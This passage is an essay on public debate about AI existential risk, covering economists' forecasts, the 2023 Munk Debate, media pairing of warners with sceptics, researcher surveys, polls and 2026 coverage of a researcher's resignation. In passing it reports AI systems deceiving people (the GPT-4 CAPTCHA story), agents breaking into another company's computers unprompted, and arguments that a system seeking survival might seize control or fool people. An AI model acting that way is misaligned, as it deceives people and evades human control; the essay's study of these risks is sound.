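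Acemoglu's forecasts concern premise 1. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about two-thirds of 1 per cent in total over ten years. In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler, July 2026), Cowen asked whether he wanted to revise this estimate, and Acemoglu said he would revise it upwards, "but not radically". The models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications that ordinary businesses need had developed slowly. Cowen expected AI to add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth each year, as computers did in the late 1990s, and rejected both "utopian" and "dystopian" estimates.

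Productivity statistics are a poor guide to danger because they measure how widely businesses use a technology as well as what it can do. A system could prove the Riemann hypothesis before most companies had worked out how to use it for routine tasks such as invoicing. Slow adoption offers some protection under premise 4, since an AI that no bank or power station relies on has fewer ways to gain control. But a laboratory can use its own system to build the next one without waiting for other businesses to adopt it.

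In autumn 2026 Acemoglu moved closer to the safety advocates on one point, misalignment. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects seven questions that Acemoglu posted on Twitter, with replies by the economist Joshua Gans. Acemoglu first asks whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". He writes that plants and insects pursue goals without anyone directing them, but we don't call that intelligence, which is general and well adapted to its surroundings. He thinks AI companies may be producing systems with impressive skills and warped behaviour. Gans quotes a related article in which Acemoglu calls it "obvious" that current models act in ways misaligned with human objectives. Gans then asks whose objectives those are.

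Acemoglu thus accepts much of premise 2 but doubts premise 1. His distinction matters for policy because distorted systems might need different training methods, and he prefers specialised models to one general model. The distinction is less reassuring about safety, since a system with uneven abilities can still be dangerous.

### A change of mind in 2026

Among well-known economists, Noah Smith, a former finance professor who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, changed his position most clearly. In 2023 he argued that language models would not destroy the human race, and early in 2026 he still expected superintelligence to live peacefully alongside people. A couple of months later he wrote that AI would inevitably disempower humanity. When readers asked what had changed, he explained in his post *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he had been in a worse mood because his rabbit was sick, but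 also that things had become scarier since 2023.

Smith had earlier put the risk of total extinction at 0.1 per cent, but he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that his estimate had gone up. He described AI as developing from a chatbot into a genie and then a god, and had come to think that "a genie is more dangerous than a god". A genie grants the wishes of whoever holds the lamp, so unlike the core argument, this fear doesn't depend on a machine having its own goals.

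## The 2023 Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Toronto series on public issues, held a debate in a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall on the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The audience voted before and after hearing both sides, which revealed their beliefs more directly than interest rates or bets reveal people's beliefs about extinction. Pinker refused to enter this kind of public contest in 2026.

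Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the resolution. Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, had helped lead a public call for a pause in AI development. Their opponents were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute. All four were scientists who had worked on AI, so when LeCun and Mitchell made several of the same arguments as Pinker, the audience heard them from specialists.

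### Three routes to disaster

According to Video Highlight's running summary of the recording, *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark opened with the history of weapons, from rocks to nuclear bombs. He argued that one mistake or one attacker can do more damage as technology grows more powerful. He concluded that people can learn by trial and error with weak technologies but not with superhuman AI.

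Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. He had explained them earlier that day to the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, who interviewed all four speakers before the debate for The Hub (2023). An AI system might relentlessly pursue a goal that doesn't match ours, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing forests for money. A person who wants to kill as many people as possible might give that goal to an obedient system. Or people might lose out to machines. Companies with AI chief executives would beat companies without them, armies with AI generals would beat other armies, and people would no longer be needed or in control.

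Only the first of these is the core argument for existential risk. Malicious use doesn't require a misaligned AI, and the competitive route resembles the gradual loss of control described in the Singapore Consensus. A listener could therefore reject premises 2 and 3 and still vote for the resolution.

Bengio argued that the brain is a biological machine, so there is no scientific reason other machines could not match it. He had changed his mind about the danger only a few months before, because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. He was impressed that the advances had come from more computing power and data, without new science. When Griffiths asked why a machine would want to harm anyone, Bengio answered with premise 3. He added that a system that needs to survive may also need to control its surroundings, which could include fooling people.

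On the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained that Tegmark had given no credible mechanism for extinction. Their criticism was fair for the competitive route, where Tegmark described people losing control and then said only that this "could end badly". For his two other routes, he also explained why a machine might cause a disaster in much more detail than how it would do so.

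### LeCun's and Mitchell's objections

LeCun told Griffiths that AI safety was "just another engineering problem". Nobody could have made turbojets safe in 1930, before anyone had built one, and he thought the same was true of human-level AI. On stage he described starting with a system about as clever as a mouse, checking that it behaves, and only then building a cleverer one. He said that if people found they couldn't make AI safe, they wouldn't build it. As a precedent, he cited the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which seemed promising until people decided they were too dangerous.

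This is Pinker's engineering argument with a better example, but the example helps only if developers can see the danger and afford to stop. An AI company that stops alone leaves its customers to its rivals, whereas nobody lost a market by giving up on nuclear cars. LeCun also had a particular design in mind, objective-driven AI, in which developers would give a system explicit objectives and limits and could build in something like empathy. He admitted to Griffiths that nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works". The design would also have to overcome Russell's objection that people cannot list everything they care about.

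Like Pinker, LeCun thought people were mistaking a trait of some social animals for a property of intelligence. Baboons and chimpanzees form hierarchies, he said, but orangutans have no wish to dominate anyone. Bengio's point about survival already counters this, since it doesn't depend on a wish to dominate. On malicious use, LeCun said that good people outnumber bad ones and are better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. As evidence, he said that social networks already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. Missing some of that material is tolerable, but a defence against engineered diseases might have to work every time.

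Mitchell had already debated the subject for the same organisation in February 2021, when she opposed Russell on a podcast over the motion that the quest for true AI was "one of the great existential risks of our time" (CHAI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). Mitchell (2019) had also written in a newspaper essay that speculation about aligning an imagined superintelligence was science fiction and no basis for policy.

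She made much the same case in Toronto, arguing that people had been predicting superintelligent machines since the 1950s and had always been wrong. She called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than us in every respect but lacks the common sense to understand a request. She also thought that society's many layers of institutions and technologies would protect it from a sudden shock. In her interview, she said that the only plausible route to extinction was a human villain using AI, though she didn't believe that would happen either.

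The two opponents attacked all four premises between them, but for different reasons:

| Premise | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will build far more capable systems | Accepted it, but expected a new kind of AI to replace language models first | Not in the foreseeable future |
| 2. The systems' goals may not match ours | Engineers will build in suitable goals and test each stage | A truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean |
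| 3. Most goals make resources and survival useful | Machines will have no drive to dominate | Machines are tools and want nothing |
| 4. The systems could prevail | Good people will have stronger AI | Society is too resilient |

LeCun and Mitchell disagree about premise 1. If LeCun was right that human-level AI could arrive within 20 years, Mitchell's main reason for calm no longer holds. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), Karl von Wendt, who supports the resolution, suspects that this disagreement helped them with the audience because LeCun seemed moderate beside Mitchell, while Bengio and Tegmark held almost identical views. He calls the idea highly speculative.

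Mitchell was at her best on the evidence about existing systems. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. Mitchell looked into the story and found that a person had suggested hiring someone, guided the model with prompts and, because GPT-4 had no web access, typed everything in. Her correction was fair in 2023, but it wouldn't apply to the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's computers in 2026 without anyone suggesting it.

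LeCun made a bolder prediction, telling Griffiths that the language models of the time would "disappear" within five years, replaced by systems that could reason, plan and be easier to control. The five years end in June 2028. So far developers have taught language models to reason instead of replacing them, and such models now prove famous theorems. LeCun also called the models "intrinsically unsafe", but said he was not worried because he had a solution, by which he meant his own design. He did not believe that scaling them up would produce human-level intelligence. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he still considers them useful but a dead end on the way to superintelligence. If they do lead to superintelligence, his view that they are unsafe supports premise 2.

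### How the speakers talked past each other

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Bengio and Tegmark but was unhappy with both sides. *Munk AI debate* (Byrnes, 2023) lists five confusions, and the recording and interviews confirm most of them.

The first confusion is over whether to count people's efforts to prevent a disaster. Fires rarely spread through modern cities, so an outside observer can call them a minor problem. The fire chief has to take them seriously, because they are minor only as a result of the fire department's work. LeCun spoke like the observer, while Bengio and Tegmark spoke like the fire chief. Bengio noticed this on stage. *Munk Debate on AI* (2025) quotes his reply to LeCun that proposing solutions to the safety problem means "there is a problem that needs to be fixed". Byrnes thinks this confusion did little harm. But LeCun's whole case was that engineers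 would deal with the danger, so the confusion may be the main reason he and Bengio agreed about so much and still opposed each other.

Byrnes also complains that the speakers kept discussing when dangerous AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the resolution specified no date or type of AI. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, everyone would call it an existential threat. Mitchell relied most on timing. She told Griffiths that she could not possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years, so strictly speaking she had no objection to a resolution without a date. Byrnes says Bengio came close to conceding that only AI within 20 years would be worth worrying about. If so, Bengio misrepresented his own view, because he had told Griffiths that people should start work whether dangerous AI was three years away or thirty.

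The other three confusions are easy to find in the recording:

- Both sides used associations to make the other look foolish or reckless. Mitchell compared fear of AI with unfounded fear of vaccines, and Tegmark asked about a more intelligent Hitler.
- Both sides drifted into policy. LeCun used part of his opening statement to defend open-source AI, and Tegmark wanted companies to prove their systems safe, as drug makers must. Somebody can believe in a danger and still oppose a particular law against it. Byrnes himself was weakly against a ban on large training runs.
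- Mitchell argued in her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracts people from disinformation and bias. Byrnes replies that by this logic climate change distracts from obesity. The argument also assumes that the resolution is false, because a real chance of extinction would deserve attention even at some cost to other causes.

Byrnes thinks the real disagreement with LeCun is technical. He believes LeCun's design would produce systems that pursue their own interests with no regard for people. He also believes LeCun's other reassurances depend on the design. For example, good people can't use safe AI to stop dangerous AI if nobody knows how to make safe AI.

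Byrnes would first challenge Mitchell's confidence. Thirty years before the debate, people boasted of home computers with eight megabytes of memory, and deep learning was an obscure corner of the field. Byrnes also doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI, but he thinks nobody should be 99 per cent sure that no other method will within 30 years. He answers her claim about requests with the usual reply to Pinker, that a machine could understand what people want without caring about it, and compares such a machine to an intelligent sociopath. His reply leaves open how often training will produce one.

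### The vote

At the start, 67 per cent of voters supported the resolution and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said the debate might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, called it a draw for the time being, and promised to email a ballot to everyone who had bought a ticket. The video ends with an unexplained figure of 61 to 39.

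The organisers later published a count of 64 per cent for and 36 per cent against, which a reader copied into the comments below von Wendt's post. The reader also copied a gain of 4 points for the opponents and attributed the mismatch to rounding. Rounding could explain it, because a fall from 67.4 to 63.6 per cent, for example, is 3.8 points, which rounds to 4, while the percentages themselves round to 67 and 64, which are 3 points apart. The organisers' own page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), now gives a 3-point swing and a win for the opponents.

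In this format, the side that gains votes wins. LeCun and Mitchell therefore won, although nearly two-thirds of voters still disagreed with them. The rule makes sense as a test of persuasion, because otherwise the side with the popular opinion would usually win regardless of how well it argued. But a side that begins with 67 per cent can gain at most 33 points and lose up to 67.

Outlets emphasized different parts of the result. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported that the opponents had won by gaining 4 per cent, while noting the clear majority on the other side. The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) led with the majority. Its summary mistakenly added that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, but 3 points was the net swing. The swing would have been the same if 17 per cent of the audience had switched to the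 opponents and 14 per cent had switched the other way, although 31 per cent would have changed their minds.

### What an audience vote can measure

A swing of 3 points could easily be chance. Suppose 1,000 people voted in each round, independently of each other. The standard error, or typical size of a chance error, for a share *p* of *n* voters is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 1.5 points for each round and 2.1 points for the difference between them. Even if nobody had changed their mind, a gap of at least 3 points in either direction would appear about one time in six.

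More voters would reduce this error, but the people who answered the email may still not have been the people who voted in the hall. Suppose that 670 of 1,000 people supported the resolution at the start and nobody changed their mind. If half of the supporters and 57 per cent of the opponents returned the ballot, the second result would be 335 votes to 188, or 64 per cent to 36, which matches the published result.

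Some audience members may also have understood the question differently in the second vote. Griffiths read out Bostrom's definition of existential risk partway through the debate, so someone who had at first taken "existential threat" to mean a very serious danger could have switched to no without thinking AI any safer.

A yes-or-no vote also doesn't show how large people think the risk is. Tegmark told the audience, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called it "negligible". On Tegmark's reading, a person who puts the risk at 1 per cent should vote the same way as one who puts it at 90, so a debate could cut everyone's estimate from 50 per cent to 5 and leave the vote unchanged. Numerical estimates can also cause confusion. Von Wendt at first listed 10 to 50 per cent as Bengio's estimate of the existential risk. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining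 that the figure was the chance of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 avoided some of these problems. Nate Soares gave a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky, followed by a conversation covering both sides. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers gave people the same survey before and after, and matched the answers of 89 of them. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 per cent.

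Matching each person's answers shows who changed their mind and in which direction, which the Toronto vote could not show. The Harvard survey also asked for a probability, on the condition that AI development continued unimpeded. This condition separates the risk of unimpeded development from the chance that someone prevents the harm, because LeCun could accept that the risk is high and still expect engineers to prevent it. But the 70 per cent is no better a guide to public opinion than Toronto's 64. People who spend an evening at a talk about a book with that title are probably more worried than most, and the author had just spoken to them.

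## News coverage that pairs famous warners with famous skeptics

News reports can unintentionally give two sides equal time, as staged debates do deliberately. When a famous person warns that AI could end humanity, the warning is news because of who said it. The reporter can't check the claim before the deadline, so an editor asks for another view, and a famous sceptic can usually supply a good quote. Readers then see one clever person on each side and may conclude that experts are divided, though this claim about readers needs its own evidence.

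### Hawking, Musk, Pinker and Zuckerberg

On 2 December 2014 the BBC published an interview in which Stephen Hawking said that AI could end the human race. The article's writer, Rory Cellan-Jones, added that "others are less gloomy" and quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time". Carpenter was not famous, and he barely disagreed with Hawking, since he also said that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, ignore us or conceivably destroy us.

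Steven Pinker, who answered Edge's question about thinking machines soon afterwards, suited the role of skeptic better. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), an article urging readers to take AI seriously, quotes his "alpha-male" passage as the main view to refute. Michael Shermer's 2017 column in Scientific American opened with warnings from Elon Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, then cited Pinker to reassure readers. Pinker made the pairing himself in the 2018 extract in Popular Science. He named Musk and Hawking as smart people who took the danger seriously "if a bit hypocritically", since one sold self-driving cars and the other spoke through a synthesiser. He then claimed that most AI experts agreed with him.

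In February 2018 Pinker joked to Wired that Musk would stop building self-driving cars if he were serious about the threat. Musk replied on Twitter that if even Pinker couldn't tell the narrow AI in a car from general AI, humanity was "in deep trouble", and CNBC ran a story on the two remarks. Musk's point was stronger, because premise 1 of the core argument concerns machines far more capable than people, not the software in a car.

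Musk's quarrel with Mark Zuckerberg the year before had been much bigger news. On 15 July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. Eight days later, a viewer asked Zuckerberg about Musk's fears during a Facebook Live session. Zuckerberg called doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" and said that opponents of AI were arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis, but he did not address any of the four premises. Musk tweeted that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". A member of the public had prompted the exchange and it took place on social media, so editors did not have to look for an opposing view.

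None of these four celebrities was an AI researcher. Readers who took the exchanges as a sample of expert opinion were wrong about both sides, since Hawking's fame as a physicist was no more relevant than Pinker's as a psychologist.

### Who the press quotes about AI

A few cases can't show how common the pairing was. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, comes closest to a count of sources. It covers 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60 per cent were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, about twice the share from universities. Musk appeared in 12 per cent of the articles.

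Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz instead studied the tone of thirty years of New York Times coverage, up to 2016. They found that discussion of AI had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worry about losing control of it had grown in the later years. So the typical AI story of the period was an upbeat one about a product and did not mention extinction. Neither study counted how often articles followed a famous warner with a famous sceptic.

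### False balance in climate reporting

Critics often call such pairings false balance, meaning coverage that gives two sides equal weight when expert opinion or evidence is lopsided. The idea gained much of its standing from research on news coverage of climate change. "Balance as Bias" (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, sampled 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation could explain it. Climate scientists had largely settled that question by the end of the period, so the newspapers misinformed their readers by following the respected professional rule of balance.

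The habit faded in climate coverage. Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) examined 4,856 articles from newspapers in five countries between 2005 and 2019, and judged that 90 per cent represented the science accurately. Contrarians' visibility was slower to change. Alexander Petersen and colleagues (2019) compared 386 prominent climate contrarians with 386 leading climate scientists and found that the contrarians appeared in 49 per cent more media articles, though the two groups were about level in mainstream outlets.

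The psychologist Derek Koehler tested the effect on readers in 2016. He gave people counts of how a panel of experts had divided on various questions, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Despite having the counts, those who read the comments were worse at telling questions on which the experts nearly all agreed from questions on which they were split. This is the best evidence for the last step of the mechanism, although the study was not about AI and the commentators were not celebrities.

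### What AI researchers believe

Whether pairing a warner with a skeptic creates false balance depends on what the experts think. Pinker, who had three surveys available to him, wrote in 2018 that most experts in AI were among the smart people who "aren't losing sleep."

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed researchers in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The 170 who replied thought that AI would probably reach overall human ability by 2040–50, and put the chance that superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad at about one in three. Many of them had attended conferences on general AI or its philosophy, so they were probably more worried than most researchers. The 29 highly cited researchers who replied put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 per cent on average.

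In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, got a more reassuring result from a survey of 80 fellows of the field's main American association. He asked them when superintelligence would arrive, but not whether it would be dangerous, and 92.5 per cent said it would take more than 25 years or never happen.

The third and largest was the first of a series that Katja Grace leads at AI Impacts, a research group. It was hardly obscure, since by one ranking, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions, it was the sixteenth most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Grace and her colleagues have now run the survey four times with researchers who publish at leading AI conferences:

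| Survey | Researchers | Chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome | Want society to give safety research more priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Median 5 per cent | 48 per cent |
| 2022 | 738 | Median 5 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Median 5 per cent, mean 16.2 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 2024 | 1,580 | More than half said at least 10 per cent | 72 per cent |

Alexander used the 2024 figures against the charge of a corporate plot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* explains that the 2023 averages come from the 1,321 people who answered one version of the question. That year's median and mean differ because a minority gave very high estimates.

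The rise in 2024 may be smaller than it looks. In the 2023 survey, the share of researchers who gave extinction at least a 10 per cent chance ranged from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 replied, and nobody knows whether worried researchers were more likely to reply than unworried ones. The surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe but weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because people who build AI systems are not experts in forecasting their effects on the world.

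Pinker's claim was half right when he made it. In the 2016 survey, 63 per cent of researchers said that working on the alignment problem, as Stuart Russell had described it, was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, which suggests they were not very worried. But half of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 per cent or more, and four times as many wanted safety research to have more priority as wanted it to have less. A reader of *Enlightenment Now* would not have guessed either of these last two findings. By 2024 the claim was also out of date. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, although people can want that for reasons other than extinction.

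### Whether the term fits AI

About 97 per cent of the climate papers that took a position on the cause of recent warming attributed it to people. Two of those papers picked at random would disagree about 6 per cent of the time, so a report that always quotes one from each side greatly exaggerates the disagreement. AI researchers are much more divided. If slightly more than half of them put the risk at 10 per cent or higher, two picked at random would fall on opposite sides of that line about half the time, and a report that quotes one from each side represents them fairly.

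Pairing one warner with one skeptic understates the 72 per cent majority who think safety research deserves more priority. It would also make opinion on which risks to worry about first look more orderly than it is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. If they had chosen at random, 12.5 per cent would have picked each item. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 per cent chose, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent.

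Climate scientists were also explaining something that had already happened and could test their explanations against measurements, whereas AI researchers are guessing about machines that nobody has built. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, so a newspaper that sets one against the other is reporting a real dispute among specialists.

The more serious distortion is that the format favours extremes. A warner who expects doom and a sceptic who finds the idea preposterous make a lively article, but a typical respondent to the 2024 survey holds neither view. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent agrees with the sceptic that we will probably be fine, and with the warner that the risk is far too high. Voters at the Munk Debate could not express this view either.

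### The weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Hinton told the BBC that that figure was not unreasonable, but cautioned that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *‘Really scary’*).

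Other insiders had given similar warnings before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jan Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI had 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg thinks the timing explains much of the difference, because Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year and were receptive to criticism of the industry. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it. This can happen as easily whether a warning is true or false, so the size of Coxon's audience has no bearing on whether he was right.

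The coverage didn't follow the pattern of 2014 to 2018. Some outlets sought no counterweight at all:

- Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, led with the experts who agreed.
- Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine experts who thought AI could kill everyone.
- Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed the odds that Hinton, Musk and Dario Amodei had given, and named no one who thought them too high.

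Fortune (2026) mentioned only unnamed "skeptics" who suspected the companies of trying to make their products seem all-powerful.

When reporters looked for another view, they mostly went to specialists. Vennavally-Rao spoke to Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Ontario, who did not share Hubinger's estimate, which he thought was "thrown out for effect", but called Coxon's concerns reasonable. For *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall interviewed people who defend computer networks. One of them, Artem Dinaburg, said the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and declined to predict the future. Like Carpenter in 2014, these specialists disputed how large or how near the danger was, but did not call it imaginary.

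The closest match to the old format is The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. It sets Hubinger, Hinton and Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, against Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. Michael said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He was not a neutral judge, since the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic and had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from the company.

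Marcus had filled the same role in 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement, when The Star published an interview with him, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he complains that journalists too rarely separate what Coxon was in a position to know, such as what his colleagues believed, from what he was only speculating about. This criticism is fair, and to meet it a reporter would have had to explain which of Coxon's statements were testimony and which were forecasts, not just quote a sceptic.

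The famous sceptics returned after the first rush of coverage. Pinker published his letter to Scott Alexander on 26 September. On 1 October, Forlini (2026) devoted a headline to LeCun: *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In late November, Shermer introduced his podcast by saying that some people building AI think it could kill us all, and that Pinker thinks their arguments need more scrutiny.

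### The backlash and its sources

Political opponents answered Coxon faster than the intellectuals did. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that by 11 September President Trump had said he had no concerns about extinction by AI. Others attacked Coxon himself. Marcus, who thinks the extinction story absurd, defended him against what he called character assassination, including a thread that portrayed Coxon, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. Marcus also complained of lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. The Next Web reported that Coxon had spent roughly four months there, after more than two years at OpenAI, and left two months before his shares would have vested. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, repeated a report of "about six weeks" but said it might have been a few months.

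The main evidence on who spread the attacks is Johnston's Twitter study. He names industry and political accounts, including those of the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and political organisations that oppose regulation, such as Leading the Future. The White House also reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", a reference to the charitable movement that has funded much AI safety research.

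Johnston is himself an advocate who founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies it considers reckless. He searched for particular lines of attack and then studied the accounts that used them, so he can show who was loud within the backlash but not what share of all criticism they produced. He found ties between accounts, but these don't show that anyone told them what to post. He does report facts that don't suit his argument, such as heavy posting by commentators with no known link to the industry, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, and a few people on the left. He also admits that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings.

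Several critics plainly had other motives. Tenbarge's subtitle describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic", a version of the charge that the companies want hype or captured regulators, and Ball also blames the industry for the story. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, describes himself as a progressive who thinks Trump is right not to overreact. He argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. This is a hope about premise 2, and the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect it. His other argument, that people would have comparably powerful AI on their side, is better, but it requires those systems to be aligned.

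### Polls and experiments

Public concern about AI has grown, which suggests that famous sceptics did not cancel out the warnings. Monmouth University asked Americans in 2015 and 2023 whether they worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence, and the share who did rose from 44 to 55 per cent. Later polls used different questions. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, and Express News' *63 فیصد امریکی سمجھتے ہیں کہ اے آئی انسانیت کے ختم کرسکتی* (2026) reports, in Urdu, on a survey of 2,064 people that Politico published. Franzen cites a third, by Blue Rose Research, with about 2,300 responses.

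| Date | Pollster | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Monmouth | 44 per cent worry that AI could threaten humanity's existence |
| January 2023 | Monmouth | 55 per cent, on the same question |
| May 2023 | Reuters and Ipsos | 61 per cent think AI could threaten humanity's future |
| October 2025 | Yahoo and YouGov | 53 per cent think it likely that AI will destroy humanity |
| September 2026 | Blue Rose | 64 per cent think it likely that AI will eventually threaten humanity's survival |
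| September 2026 | Politico | 63 per cent think AI could end humanity |

Only the two Monmouth figures are directly comparable. Far more people agree that something *could* happen than that it is likely, so the table can't show how much opinion moved after Coxon's post. But Blue Rose reported that the subject gained more public attention in a week than in the previous year. The firm is close to the Democratic Party, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, had criticised the firm's AI polling for leading questions.

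It is also unclear how much these answers mean to the people who give them. In the Yahoo survey, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles asks how believing that extinction is possible affects someone who then uses a chatbot to draft an email. The belief may have little effect, though people who believe in climate change also drive to work.

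Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation. In every case, participants worried considerably more about the immediate harms. This counts against Melanie Mitchell's claim in Toronto that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems. The experiments didn't test whether such talk distracts legislators, whose time is limited, or the people who decide what to fund.

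The Harvard event with Nate Soares comes closest to testing a messenger's effect. The audience's median estimate rose from between 40 and 60 per cent to 70 per cent, but everyone heard the same speaker, so nobody can separate his effect from that of his arguments.

No published study seems to isolate the effect of a famous sceptic, but researchers could easily run one. They could show one group of readers Hubinger's warning alone, a second group the warning with a reply from an unknown AI researcher, and a third the warning with the same reply under Pinker's name. They could then ask everyone how large the risk is and what share of AI researchers they think are worried. Koehler's results suggest that either reply would make researchers seem more divided than the warning alone. We can only guess whether Pinker's name would add anything, or how worried the public would be today if he, Zuckerberg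 and LeCun had kept quiet.

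## How AI safety advocates answered, up to the 2026 Pinker–Alexander letters

Safety advocates have answered the famous sceptics in books, videos, technical reports and, in September 2026, a challenge to a public debate. The challenge led Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker to exchange long letters. Much of the exchange concerned how anyone can estimate the chance of extinction and whether talking about it does harm, which the earlier answers had left open.

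### Books, videos and reports

Stuart Russell gave the fullest early answer in "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", a chapter of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He goes through the objections one at a time. Some critics deny the danger, for instance by noting that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Some change the subject to AI's benefits. Others propose a quick fix beginning "Can't we just", such as switching the machine off or keeping it in a box. To people who say it is too soon to worry, Russell replies that if a large asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution.

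A catalogue like this suits readers who already have an objection in mind and want to look up the reply. It did less to persuade the objectors. When Pinker talked with Russell the following year, he raised several of the same points. In a comment on the LessWrong forum discussion *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, one reader mainly remembered that conversation for Pinker's charge that people worried about AI project a "will to power" onto software.

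Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a newer catalogue online to accompany their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One entry, "So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?", answers that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. It adds that the book's title does not express complete certainty and is meant as the kind of warning one would give a friend who is raising a vial of poison.

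Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, replied to Pinker's Popular Science extract in a 2019 video, "A Response to Steven Pinker on AI". He went through the article passage by passage, so viewers could compare each claim with his answer without any earlier reading. But his audience was much smaller than a best-selling author's. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion named him as someone who explains the basic ideas, but added that "you could easily miss him".

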